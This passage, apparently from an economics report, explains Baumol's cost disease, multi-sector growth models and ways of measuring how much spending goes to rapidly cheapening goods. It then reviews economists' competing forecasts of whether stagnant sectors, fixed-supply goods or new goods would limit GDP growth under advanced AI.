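What happens next depends on demand. If people keep spending the same proportion of their money on each sector (σ = 1), the stagnant sector's output shrinks towards nothing compared with the other's. If they insist on buying the two goods in a fixed ratio (σ = 0), more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector, and the growth rate of the economy becomes:

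growth = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

Here t is the number of years and K is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one. If the workforce starts evenly divided and r is 3%, growth falls from 1.5% to 0.55% after 50 years and 0.14% after a century, even though the progressive sector's technology keeps improving at the same rate. After a century, under 5% of workers remain in the progressive sector.

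Baumol expected some stagnant activities to die out. Families kept paying for college as it became more expensive, but theatres were losing audiences, and hardly anybody still built or ran large stately homes. People gave up the stagnant activities they could most easily do without. Those that now take a large share of spending are the ones for which demand is least sensitive to price, so we should expect them to look like a drag on growth.

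The quartet example also shows that σ can change. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with very large gains in productivity. Coey (2025), an essay on cost disease and AI, adds that a large productivity gap between two sectors gives inventors a strong incentive to develop such substitutes. So whether music counts as stagnant depends on whether the statistician's category is "live quartets" or "music".

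### Many sectors, with capital

*Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) extended the analysis to any number of sectors that use capital as well as labour and differ only in their rate of TFP growth. If sector A's TFP grows faster than sector B's, B's price rises relative to A's at a rate equal to the difference, and spending on B's output and employment in B grow relative to A's at (1 − σ) times that rate.

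If TFP grows 3% a year in sector A and 1% in sector B, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, B's price relative to A's rises 2% a year and spending on B relative to A rises 1% a year. If the two sectors start with equal shares of spending, after 50 years B's share is 62% and A's is 38%. In the long run, all the workers who make consumer goods end up in the sector with the slowest TFP growth.

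Ngai and Pissarides nevertheless reject Baumol's conclusion that growth must fade to zero. In their model the economy can grow at a constant rate throughout, because some workers always make machines, and better machines raise output in every sector. But they measure total output in units of manufactured goods. A chain-weighted index of consumption behaves differently. Its growth in their model works out at:

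growth in real consumption = average TFP growth + α/(1 − α) × TFP growth in manufacturing

where α is capital's share of income and the average uses spending shares as weights. Suppose α is one-third and manufacturing TFP grows 2% a year, so better machines contribute 1 point. If average TFP growth starts at 1.5% and the slowest sector manages 0.5%, real consumption growth falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. Baumol was right that growth slows, but capital puts a floor under it.

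Ngai and Pissarides support a low σ with evidence that the relative quantities of different goods people consume have changed much less than relative spending on them. They also describe a competing explanation, that people buy different things as they get richer, which could shift spending even if every sector improved at the same rate. Both effects can operate at once, and the formula for estimating σ wrongly counts any income effect as a price effect.

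### Services that firms buy

Baumol's drag on growth need not occur when the sector with slow productivity growth sells to other firms instead of consumers. Nicholas Oulton's *Must the growth rate decline?* (1999) compares an economy where people buy cars and haircuts with one where they buy only cars and car makers buy business services.

Suppose TFP grows 2% a year in cars and 0.5% in the other industry. If haircuts go from 20% to 40% of spending, aggregate growth falls from 1.7% to 1.4%. If business services go from 20% to 40% of car makers' costs, growth rises:

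- before: 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.1%
- after: 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2.2%

Cars keep their full weight because consumers still buy only cars, and a larger share of their cost now comes from an input that is improving slowly instead of not at all. These weights are the Domar weights from the accountancy example.

The two versions of the cheapening share give different results for this economy. With a cutoff of 2% a year, the share by consumer spending stays at 100%, because people buy only cars, and cars meet the cutoff. The share by value added falls from 80% to 60% as work moves out of car making. An analyst with only the industry figures would conclude that the technology was retreating, even though growth was speeding up.

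Oulton's result holds only if markets are competitive and TFP in the service industry is growing. Workers move into services only if car makers can readily substitute services for their own labour, meaning an elasticity of substitution above 1. Finance and business services, which fit this case, grew from 3–4% of hours worked in 1950 to around 13% in the United States, Britain and France by 1996. Oulton shows that this shift could have raised British growth. The American case is less convincing, because output per hour in those industries fell 0.08% a year from 1973 to 1996. If their TFP was also falling, moving workers into them lowered growth, unless the statistics missed improvements in their output.

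### What the industry data show

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006; journal version 2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's claims on US industries over the second half of the twentieth century. Stagnant industries had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Industries with faster technological progress tended to add fewer jobs and hours, except in manufacturing. The stagnant industries' share of the economy grew, which lowered overall productivity growth.

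These results suggest that σ is between 0 and 1. If σ were 0, buyers would not have cut back on the stagnant industries' output when it became more expensive. If σ were 1 or more, those industries' share of spending would not have grown, unless rising incomes caused the shift. By Baqaee and Farhi's figures for 1948 to 2014, described earlier, shifts in spending lowered TFP growth by about 0.16 percentage points a year, or about a sixth.

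### Farming and semiconductors

Farming is a clear example of a transformed sector with a small share. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), 80–90% of American workers farmed in the eighteenth century, and fewer than 2% do now. Farm corn costs about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If corn became free and the shop passed on the whole saving, the bag would still cost about $3.90. Most of that pays for shops, factories and truck drivers.

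A cheapening share with a 3% cutoff would have missed the transformation of farming even at its height. If 85% of workers once fed the country and 2% can do so today, output per farm worker has risen at least 42-fold, or 1.6% a year over about 230 years. If farms also produce twice as much food per person, including exports, the rate is 1.9%. Food would have had to become about a thousand times cheaper relative to wages to reach the cutoff. The comparison is rough because farms now buy fertiliser and machinery that other workers make, but correcting for that would lower the rate.

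Semiconductors would have passed almost any cutoff while their prices were falling fastest, but they would have had little weight because they were always a small part of spending. AI Frontiers puts business investment in computer equipment and software at no more than about 4% of GDP, and notes that households spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers. In the farming case, the share stays low because farming improved too slowly to pass the cutoff.

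### What real GDP leaves out

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet Wentworth thinks a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost more than a hundred times an average person's income in 1960, if anyone could have made one.

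In a simple example, an economy produces apples and brass, and people buy 3 units of each at $1. The price of brass then falls to 10 cents and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36, because each unit of brass counts for a tenth as much. Wentworth argues that statisticians keep moving to recent prices, so the long-run GDP curve mostly reflects the goods that are still expensive. If so, a smooth GDP curve is not evidence that technology advances smoothly, and even a huge jump in AI might not disturb it.

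This is too strong for the chain-weighted figures that the United States publishes. The Fisher index for the example is √(3 × 1.36) = 2.02, so official real GDP would double, and all of that growth would come from brass. Chain-weighting weights each improvement by the good's share of spending at the time. Wentworth mentions chaining and grants that rapid growth in one sector can lift the total for a few years. In the ten-year example above, real GDP grows 6.9% in the first year, which would be very hard to miss. The argument works much better for goods that people spend little on while they improve, such as transistors in 1960, and for the later years of any transformation with σ below 1.

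Using 1960 prices would overstate the value of today's transistors, since nobody in 1960 would have bought billions of them at those prices. Wentworth accepts that GDP at old prices does not measure how much better off people are, but recommends it as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from the past.

Coey makes the related point that the growth rate can be near zero after a large gain. In one example, people want exactly one unit of code for every house, half the workforce starts out making each, and only coding improves. Growth fades to zero as workers move into building, but by then people have twice as many houses and twice as much code, which matches the ceiling of 2 in the table for σ = 0 and a share of 50%. With σ = 0.5 they would end up four times as rich. Coey concedes that adding up all past growth would recover the gain, but only if people divide their spending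 the same way whether they are rich or poor.

### Repairs to the weights

An analyst can try to keep past improvements counted in the share by changing the weights or the test. The next table applies four versions of the share to the ten-year example, with σ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 20% a year. The sector's price stops falling after year 10.

| Version | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
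| Current weights | 17% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Weights from year 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Price has at least halved since year 0, with weights from year 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Has ever passed the cutoff, with current weights | 17% | 9% | 4% | 4% |

Fixed base-year weights remove the effect of σ while the price is falling, but they are just as wrong in the other direction when σ is above 1. With σ = 2, the sector would take 90% of spending by year 10, while its base-year weight would still be 20%. Because of this error, and because they leave out new products, fixed weights work best over a decade or less.

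Measuring the cumulative price fall since a base year captures slow transformations, such as that of farming, and keeps a sector in the total after its price settles. But ordinary progress eventually pushes almost every good past the threshold. If wages outpace prices by 1.5% a year, the typical good halves in price relative to wages in about 47 years. Comparing each good's price with the average price instead of with wages prevents this, but misses any improvement that all goods share. Measurement errors also accumulate. If the official index overstates price growth by 1.1 points a year, as the Boskin Commission estimated for the CPI, a good whose true price halved over 30 years would appear to have fallen in price by only 31%.

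Counting every good that has ever passed the 10% cutoff makes false alarms permanent. Eggs and health insurance passed it in July 2026 and would stay on the list. If goods are weighted by current spending, the total also still shrinks as spending moves to other goods, which is the original problem. Counting goods without weights avoids this, but the result then depends on how finely the agency divides its categories. A list that splits electronics into twenty products and keeps rent as one would make the economy look far more transformed than it is.

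None of the three fully replaces current weights. The accumulated contribution to growth is a better companion to them. Each year, every good that passes the cutoff contributes its share of spending times the fall in its log relative price, and the measure is the sum of these contributions over all years. This is the Törnqvist calculation from the first section, applied only to goods that pass the cutoff. In the example, the yearly contributions add up to 0.36 in logs, which is the 44% rise in output. The total doesn't shrink when spending moves away or the price settles, and it needs no base year. But it combines a sector's size with its speed of improvement, so a small sector improving very fast can match a large one improving slowly.

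The base-year version is still worth publishing beside the current one, because the gap between them shows which way spending is moving. By year 10 of the example the gap is 16 points, and putting the two shares and the price fall into the formula for σ gives 0.5. If the base-year share is steady while the current share falls, the technology is still making things cheaper and buyers are spending the savings elsewhere. If both fall, fewer goods are passing the cutoff.

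## Whether stagnant sectors limit growth under advanced AI

The ceiling on output described in the previous section exists because some things stay scarce while others become cheap. Economists disagree about whether anything important would stay scarce once machines could do nearly all the work, so their forecasts differ widely. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

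### The case for a limit

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They divide production into many tasks, which either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 between tasks. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest. In the long run, output per worker then grows at:

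growth from automation = x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If x is 1% and σ is 0.5, output per worker grows 2% a year. Growth stays at 2% even when machines do 99% of the tasks, because they still take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model, growth can explode if AI automates all of production and all of research. Otherwise, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth.

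Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call those tasks "weak links" and measure how much they have mattered in the United States. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so x averaged about 1.7% a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower. The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates. At the measured rate of automation, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task, but if the true rate was half as high, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

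They also consider AI doing half of all human work at no cost. That work earns about a third of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, their preferred value, GDP would rise by just under 20%. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by only 2% even if σ were 0.5.

These are gains before anyone adjusts. The first row of the next table is Jones and Tonetti's calculation, and the other two rows extend it with the same formula.

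| What else changes when half of human work becomes free | GDP, σ = 0.3 | GDP, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 1.48 times | 2 times |
| Workers move, and firms invest until the return on capital is back where it started | 2.69 times | 4 times |

Output has a ceiling in every row, so weak links do limit growth. But the first figure is so small in large part because the displaced workers do nothing.

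To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Research improves machines, which then do more of the research. If machines everywhere improve at the average pace of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

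Which of these happens depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through research and automation. They approximate the strength of this feedback as:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + x / (1 − σ)) / growth in GDP

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the slow forecast, where human productivity grows 0.5% a year, GDP grows 3% and x is 1.7%, Φ is about 0.98, just below that threshold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 with the other inputs unchanged puts Φ at 1.3. For the computer industry, where x is 4%, Φ is about 2.1.

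The numbers also change between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version put income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes a later version in which σ is 0.2 and the fast forecast reaches 13% growth by 2040.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also forecasts a small effect, but for a different reason. According to AI Frontiers, he separates easy tasks, such as preparing a tax return, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, while hard tasks depend on context. When a good result is hard to define, Acemoglu argues, AI can learn only to imitate the average human. He therefore expects AI to affect about 5% of output and raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14%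 on the affected output. Workers who lose easy tasks move into health care, teaching and skilled trades, where AI helps little.

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a similar reason for delay. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that AI could advance rapidly and still have only a modest effect on total growth for a couple of decades.

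### The case against a limit

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, no human task is left to become a weak link. Trammell and Korinek describe this possibility in their review of growth models. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and it grows at:

growth = saving rate × robots that one robot can build in a year − fraction that wears out

Suppose each robot can build one copy of itself a year, the economy devotes 20% of its output to new robots, and 5% of robots wear out each year. Output then grows 15% a year and doubles about every five years, even if the robots never improve. If each robot could build five copies a year, output would grow 95% a year.

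Trammell asks how high this could go and notes that some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so biology already allows very rapid copying. A robot economy could also spread the work of copying over a long supply chain, while an octopus has to grow from a single egg.

The cheapening share would stay at zero during this kind of growth, even as output doubled every five years. All the growth comes from having more robots. If the robots don't improve and a person can still make as much in an hour as before, no good gets cheaper relative to wages or to other goods. Total factor productivity doesn't grow either.

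The usual objection to explosive growth is that automation will be slow and incomplete. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The table shows how much growth comes from automating one more percentage point of all tasks, if automated tasks cost nothing and workers move to the remaining ones.

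| Tasks that machines do | Growth, σ = 0.3 | Growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| From 90% to 91% | 16% | 23% |
| From 98% to 99% | 169% | 300% |

If machines take over a steady one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth looks ordinary for decades and then explodes. Aghion et al. get steady growth from the same equation because machines in their example take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. The two assumptions are nearly indistinguishable when automation begins but have opposite effects on growth when it is almost finished.

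Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automation would be slow only if AI needed far more computing power and data to finish automating the economy than to start speeding up growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model a network of research fields in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, if automation spreads fast enough.

The two sides disagree about facts of the economy, not about each other's mathematics. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines do everything, and it slows down in the robot model if even one essential task stays with people.

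### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues built a model to compare such assumptions. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published it in September 2026. The model sets σ at 0.5 and treats AI as a technology that performs some tasks more cheaply. Its three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can help with by 2030, how widely people use it for those tasks and how much it saves.

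| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

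The third row is the product of the first two, and all the task percentages are shares of the tasks people did before AI. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15% follows from the assumptions and is not a forecast.

The extreme scenario shows that growth can be rapid for a time even when tasks are gross complements. GDP is 32% above the path without AI. TFP is 13% higher, and most of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger, since firms need computers and other equipment to do the automated work. The size of the gain therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital. GDP is 21% higher if investors respond only weakly to higher returns, and 43% higher if they supply any amount of capital at the old return.

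The elasticity of substitution (σ) matters much less over so short a period. Setting σ to 0.3 in the TFP equation lowers the gain in the extreme scenario to about 12%, and setting it to 1 raises the gain to about 15%. AI does only 30% of human work in 2030 and still costs something to use, so the remaining tasks are not yet a severe constraint. Forecasters who disagree about 2030 mostly disagree about how fast AI spreads.

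Even in this scenario, spending shifts away from the work AI does. The work that involves AI in 2030 made up about 18% of spending in 2024. By the paper's equations, it makes up about 13% in 2030, although AI has more than doubled productivity in it. A cheapening share calculated with current weights would therefore be about 13%.

The model leaves out robotics, so AI can affect management, professional, sales and office work, which employs 62% of American workers, but not construction or nursing assistance. This omission matters little for a few years but a great deal later. If all of that office work became free and capital could expand at an unchanged return, output per worker in the model could rise about sevenfold, enough for more than a decade of growth at 15% a year. Growth would then return to the pace at which the remaining physical and personal work improved, unless robots took over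 that work. The analysis stops at 2030 largely for this reason.

The model also omits most of the feedback between AI and research. AI makes the economy richer and so raises the research budget, but new ideas improve AI only through the assumed savings. In the extreme scenario, this research channel adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which the paper calls a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out improvement in machines already in use before 2024, the distinction between computing power and other capital, and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and deepen a slump.

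### What the evidence says about each disagreement

The clearest disagreement is over which tasks will still need people. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for several decades to help a confused dementia patient through the night, rewire an old building, run a kindergarten, negotiate a delicate deal or play professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that economic growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. That forecast depends on robots matching a typical person at general labour by the end of this decade. Bayesian Investor thinks the remaining obstacles are mainly ordinary hardware engineering problems.

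So far AI's reach is uneven, as Acemoglu and Jones would expect. Korinek and colleagues use a measure of the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude substantially. It averages 22% in office and professional work and 1% elsewhere. But these data come from late 2025, cover one company's product, and show where people use AI rather than what it can do. They also don't show whether AI will spread to physical work.

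Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up less well. AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams, which test work he would class as hard, although exam questions have known answers and patients' cases often don't. AI Frontiers reports that Korinek rejects the distinction and treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI handling harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. It proposes using wages to test the two views. If Acemoglu is right, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up. If Korinek is right, wage gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining could explain.

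#### The value of σ

Jones and Tonetti give two pieces of evidence for a low σ. One comes from studies of how readily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so σ must be lower.

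The share of business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. The fall suggests that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1. The earlier rise fits an early phase in which a new technology draws spending away from close substitutes. AI may still be in that phase, so the history of computers since 2000 is better evidence about AI's later years than about its next few.

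Bayesian Investor replies that σ, the elasticity between tasks, limits growth only while humans do the scarce tasks, because once robots can do them, the economy can make more robots. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, while real inventors would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow through investment. Both changes would weaken the drag from slowly improving human labour, but Coey doesn't model them, so it is unclear by how much.

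#### The speed of automation

The historical automation rate, 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year, is the main evidence for slow change. Bayesian Investor objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. METR has measured steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor expects the same for physical work, which METR's measurements don't cover.

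Korinek and colleagues' scenarios allow a more direct check. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all human work. That share would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to reach the extreme scenario's 30% by the start of 2030, compared with about 1.85 for the substantial scenario and 1.35 for the modest one. A year or two of data on AI use should be enough to tell these rates apart.

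#### Goods in fixed supply

Full automation would not produce more natural beaches or paintings by dead artists. Trammell lists several goods that could hold back real GDP even if machines did all the work, including raw materials, historical objects, uncrowded roads and flight paths, some aspects of government, and services that buyers want a person to provide.

Suppose such a good takes 1% of spending, σ is 0.5, and everything else becomes 100 times as abundant. Buyers bid up the price of the fixed good until it takes half of all spending, and real output rises about 50-fold instead of nearly 100-fold. Output can never rise more than 100-fold, however abundant the other goods become, but that limit is distant because the fixed good starts with such a small share of spending.

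Land and energy could more plausibly limit growth, since production uses them as well. Trammell cites Davidson and Hadshar, who argue that a robot population would probably be multiplying extremely fast before natural resources stopped it. Nobody has observed an economy close to these limits, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about physical quantities. An early sign of approaching them would be a steady rise in the share of spending on things that nobody can make more of.

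### How new goods can hold growth steady

All the arguments so far assume a fixed list of goods or tasks. Trammell argues that real GDP might not grow explosively even if machines did everything, because people could keep shifting their spending to newly invented goods that are still expensive.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example of an economy that at first has only one good, whose output grows 2% a year. AI then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Productivity in both goods grows 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good because they value it more than additional units of the first. After 14 years, the first good gets 1/67 of spending. From then on, output of the first good doubles every year while productivity in the second stops growing. Real GDP grows 1.5% a year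 (100% / 67), which is slower than before AI. Without the second good, real GDP would double every year, but people would be much worse off.

The cheapening share in this example is also 1/67, or 1.5%, at any cutoff below 50%.

#### The model with endless new goods

In that example, the slowdown comes from one good whose productivity stops improving. Trammell's 2026 model has no such good, because every good eventually becomes free. The model has an endless numbered list of goods. At time t, every good up to number t is free, and each good n above t costs n − t, so its price falls steadily to zero. Each person has a budget of 1/4 and gets satisfaction of 1 − e^(−x) from x units of a good, so the satisfaction from any single good can't exceed 1.

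The calculation has four steps, with i standing for a good's current price:

1. People buy each good until the last dollar spent on it brings as much satisfaction as the last dollar spent on any other. This gives x = −ln i. They buy nothing that costs 1 or more.
2. A good's share of spending is price times quantity divided by the budget, or −4i ln i.
3. As the price falls, the quantity of the good grows at the rate −1/(i ln i), which becomes infinite as the price approaches zero.
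4. Share times growth is 4 for every good. Adding up all the goods priced between 0 and 1 gives real GDP growth of 4 per unit of time, forever.

A good's output grows explosively just as its share of spending falls toward zero, and the two effects cancel exactly. Trammell compares this with books, where anyone can now open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* but people spend their money on new books.

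To interpret growth of 4 per unit of time, we need to choose the length of the unit. If one unit is 200 years, real GDP grows 2% a year and each price falls by 0.005 a year. We can then calculate the cheapening share in this economy. The following figures are calculated from the model, and Trammell does not report them.

A price falls by more than 10% in a year only when it is below 0.05. The goods priced below a level k take a share of spending equal to k²(1 − 2 ln k). For k = 0.05 this is 0.0025 × 6.99, or 1.7%. So at any moment, only 1.7% of spending goes to goods that are getting more than 10% cheaper a year, in an economy where every good ends up free. (Measured against the general price level instead of wages, the figure is 1.3%.)

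The model also shows why the share is so low. People buy a good for 200 years before it becomes free, and its price falls faster than 10% a year only in the last ten of those years. By then they get 95% of the satisfaction the good could give them, so they spend little on it.

| Cutoff | Cheapening share if GDP grows 2% a year | If GDP grows 4% | If GDP grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.7% | 35.5% | 100% |
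| 10% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 24% |

The other columns assume that technology moves down the same list of goods two or ten times as fast. The share rises sharply, so in this model it is a good way to detect a general acceleration, but it can't be used to tell how many goods have already become free.

The first column resembles the US figures for July 2026, which were 1.3% at a 10% cutoff and 14.4% at a 3% cutoff. This only weakly supports the model, since eggs and health insurance made up most of the 1.3%. But it means that a share of 1% or 2% is compatible with a world in which technology eventually makes everything cheap.

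The accumulated contribution to growth comes closer to capturing what is happening. It multiplies each passing good's share of spending by its fall in log price and adds up the results. In the 2% economy, the goods that pass a 10% cutoff make up only 1.7% of spending but account for a fifth of all growth.

#### Why the route matters

New goods also make real GDP depend on the order of events. In Trammell's example, the quantity of food grows 5% a year, and the quantity of string quartets grows 1% a year once someone invents them. The invention makes people better off, but real GDP growth falls towards 1% as spending moves to quartets. If quartets then disappear, people have the same amount of food as if quartets had never existed, but measured real GDP is lower.

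This happens because the yearly spending shares in a chain-weighted index depend on the path the economy took. The index gives the same total for every path only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. In reality, rich households spend a smaller share of their budget on basic food. The accumulated contribution to growth has the same problem because it also sums yearly terms weighted by current shares.

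Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell in 2025, argued that this is still essentially Baumol's point. In Riedel's version of the two-good example, both goods exist from the start and nothing becomes automated, yet growth still slows once people have enough of the fast-improving good. The slowdown therefore comes from people's preferences, which AI does not obviously change, so past experience remains a reasonable guide. Riedel expects rapid growth after full automation as long as some people have unlimited wants, such as exploring other galaxies.

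Trammell's distinction still matters for forecasting. Baumol's argument depends on a sector that machines can't improve, so it would no longer apply under full automation. Even then, new goods can create a bottleneck each time machines remove one. But the model works only if invention keeps adding goods that are slow to become cheap, and Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this explains the near-constant growth of recent history.

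#### Trammell's odds, and the wrong yardstick

Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply permanently holds back real GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen and machines automate everything, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together, these imply about a one-in-two chance (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. The middle half of his estimates for peak growth under full automation runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. These are one economist's judgments, and he says he is better at producing ideas than at weighing them.

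Trammell points out that governments could remove several of the possible bottlenecks by law. If they banned renting beaches and selling historical objects, people would spend on other things and real GDP would again grow explosively, but nobody would be better off. He concludes that real GDP is the wrong measure in such a world. Robots could be multiplying very quickly and making everything that people can make today almost free, and the growth rate might still look ordinary because spending had shifted to new goods or beach rentals.

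He doubts that any single number can replace real GDP growth. He would track energy consumption to see how quickly people are using up natural resources on the largest scale. He prefers to measure how well off people are using interest rates and what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. He sees one possible use for real GDP growth, as a rough guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending follows their attention.

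## Checking the result against other indicators

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace real GDP growth, and that doubt applies to the cheapening share too. A low share can have several causes, and data on productivity, income, capital, jobs and free services can help distinguish them.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether computing and AI were about to push the economy past a point where improvements feed on one another and growth rises rapidly. If so, six things should be true:

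- Firms can readily replace labour with capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1).
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The capital stock is growing faster than output.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a growing part of that stock.
- The official accounts are missing a growing amount of productivity growth.

Nordhaus concluded from these indicators that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing, and the capital stock was slowly shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock were rising, but at that pace each would have needed about a century or more to become dominant. Wage growth, which should speed up before a singularity, was slowing. Prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly.

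Most of these tests would detect machines taking over more of the work even if nothing got cheaper, which prices would miss. But dividing the amount of change remaining by the current rate of change is a poor way to forecast an event that would itself alter that rate.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this approach into a dashboard, the Transformation Tracker. Brynjolfsson directs the lab, and Trammell works on the project. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The lab left out substitutability and unrecorded productivity because nobody publishes regular, consistent estimates of them. It also left out the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could move either way. It may rise while firms accumulate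 machines before automation raises output much, but it should fall once machines run production and each unit of capital produces more and more.

The lab added measures of output, interest rates, energy and supply chains, for a total of 12 indicators. These were the readings on 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy consumption; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
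| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and R&D's share of business capital |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall. In May, seven indicators in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) were neutral and three were mild.

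None of the tracker's 12 indicators is a price decline, so the tracker is a largely independent check on the cheapening share. Interest rates add information about people's expectations that prices can't. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. But rates also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

The supply-chain measure is the share of each dollar spent on a good that eventually goes to the owners of capital. Suppose a $100 circuit board costs its maker $40 in wages and $20 in parts, leaving $40 for capital, and the parts maker splits its revenue evenly between workers and capital. Capital then receives $40 + $10 = $50, or 50% of the board's price. At 100%, machines could make more machines without any workers along the chain. This is the robot economy described earlier, which the cheapening share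 can't detect. The supply-chain measure has been flat so far.

#### How the tracker grades an indicator

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the series strays from it. The lab then simulates many paths for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's 2010 level, and compares the actual one-year average with them. An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

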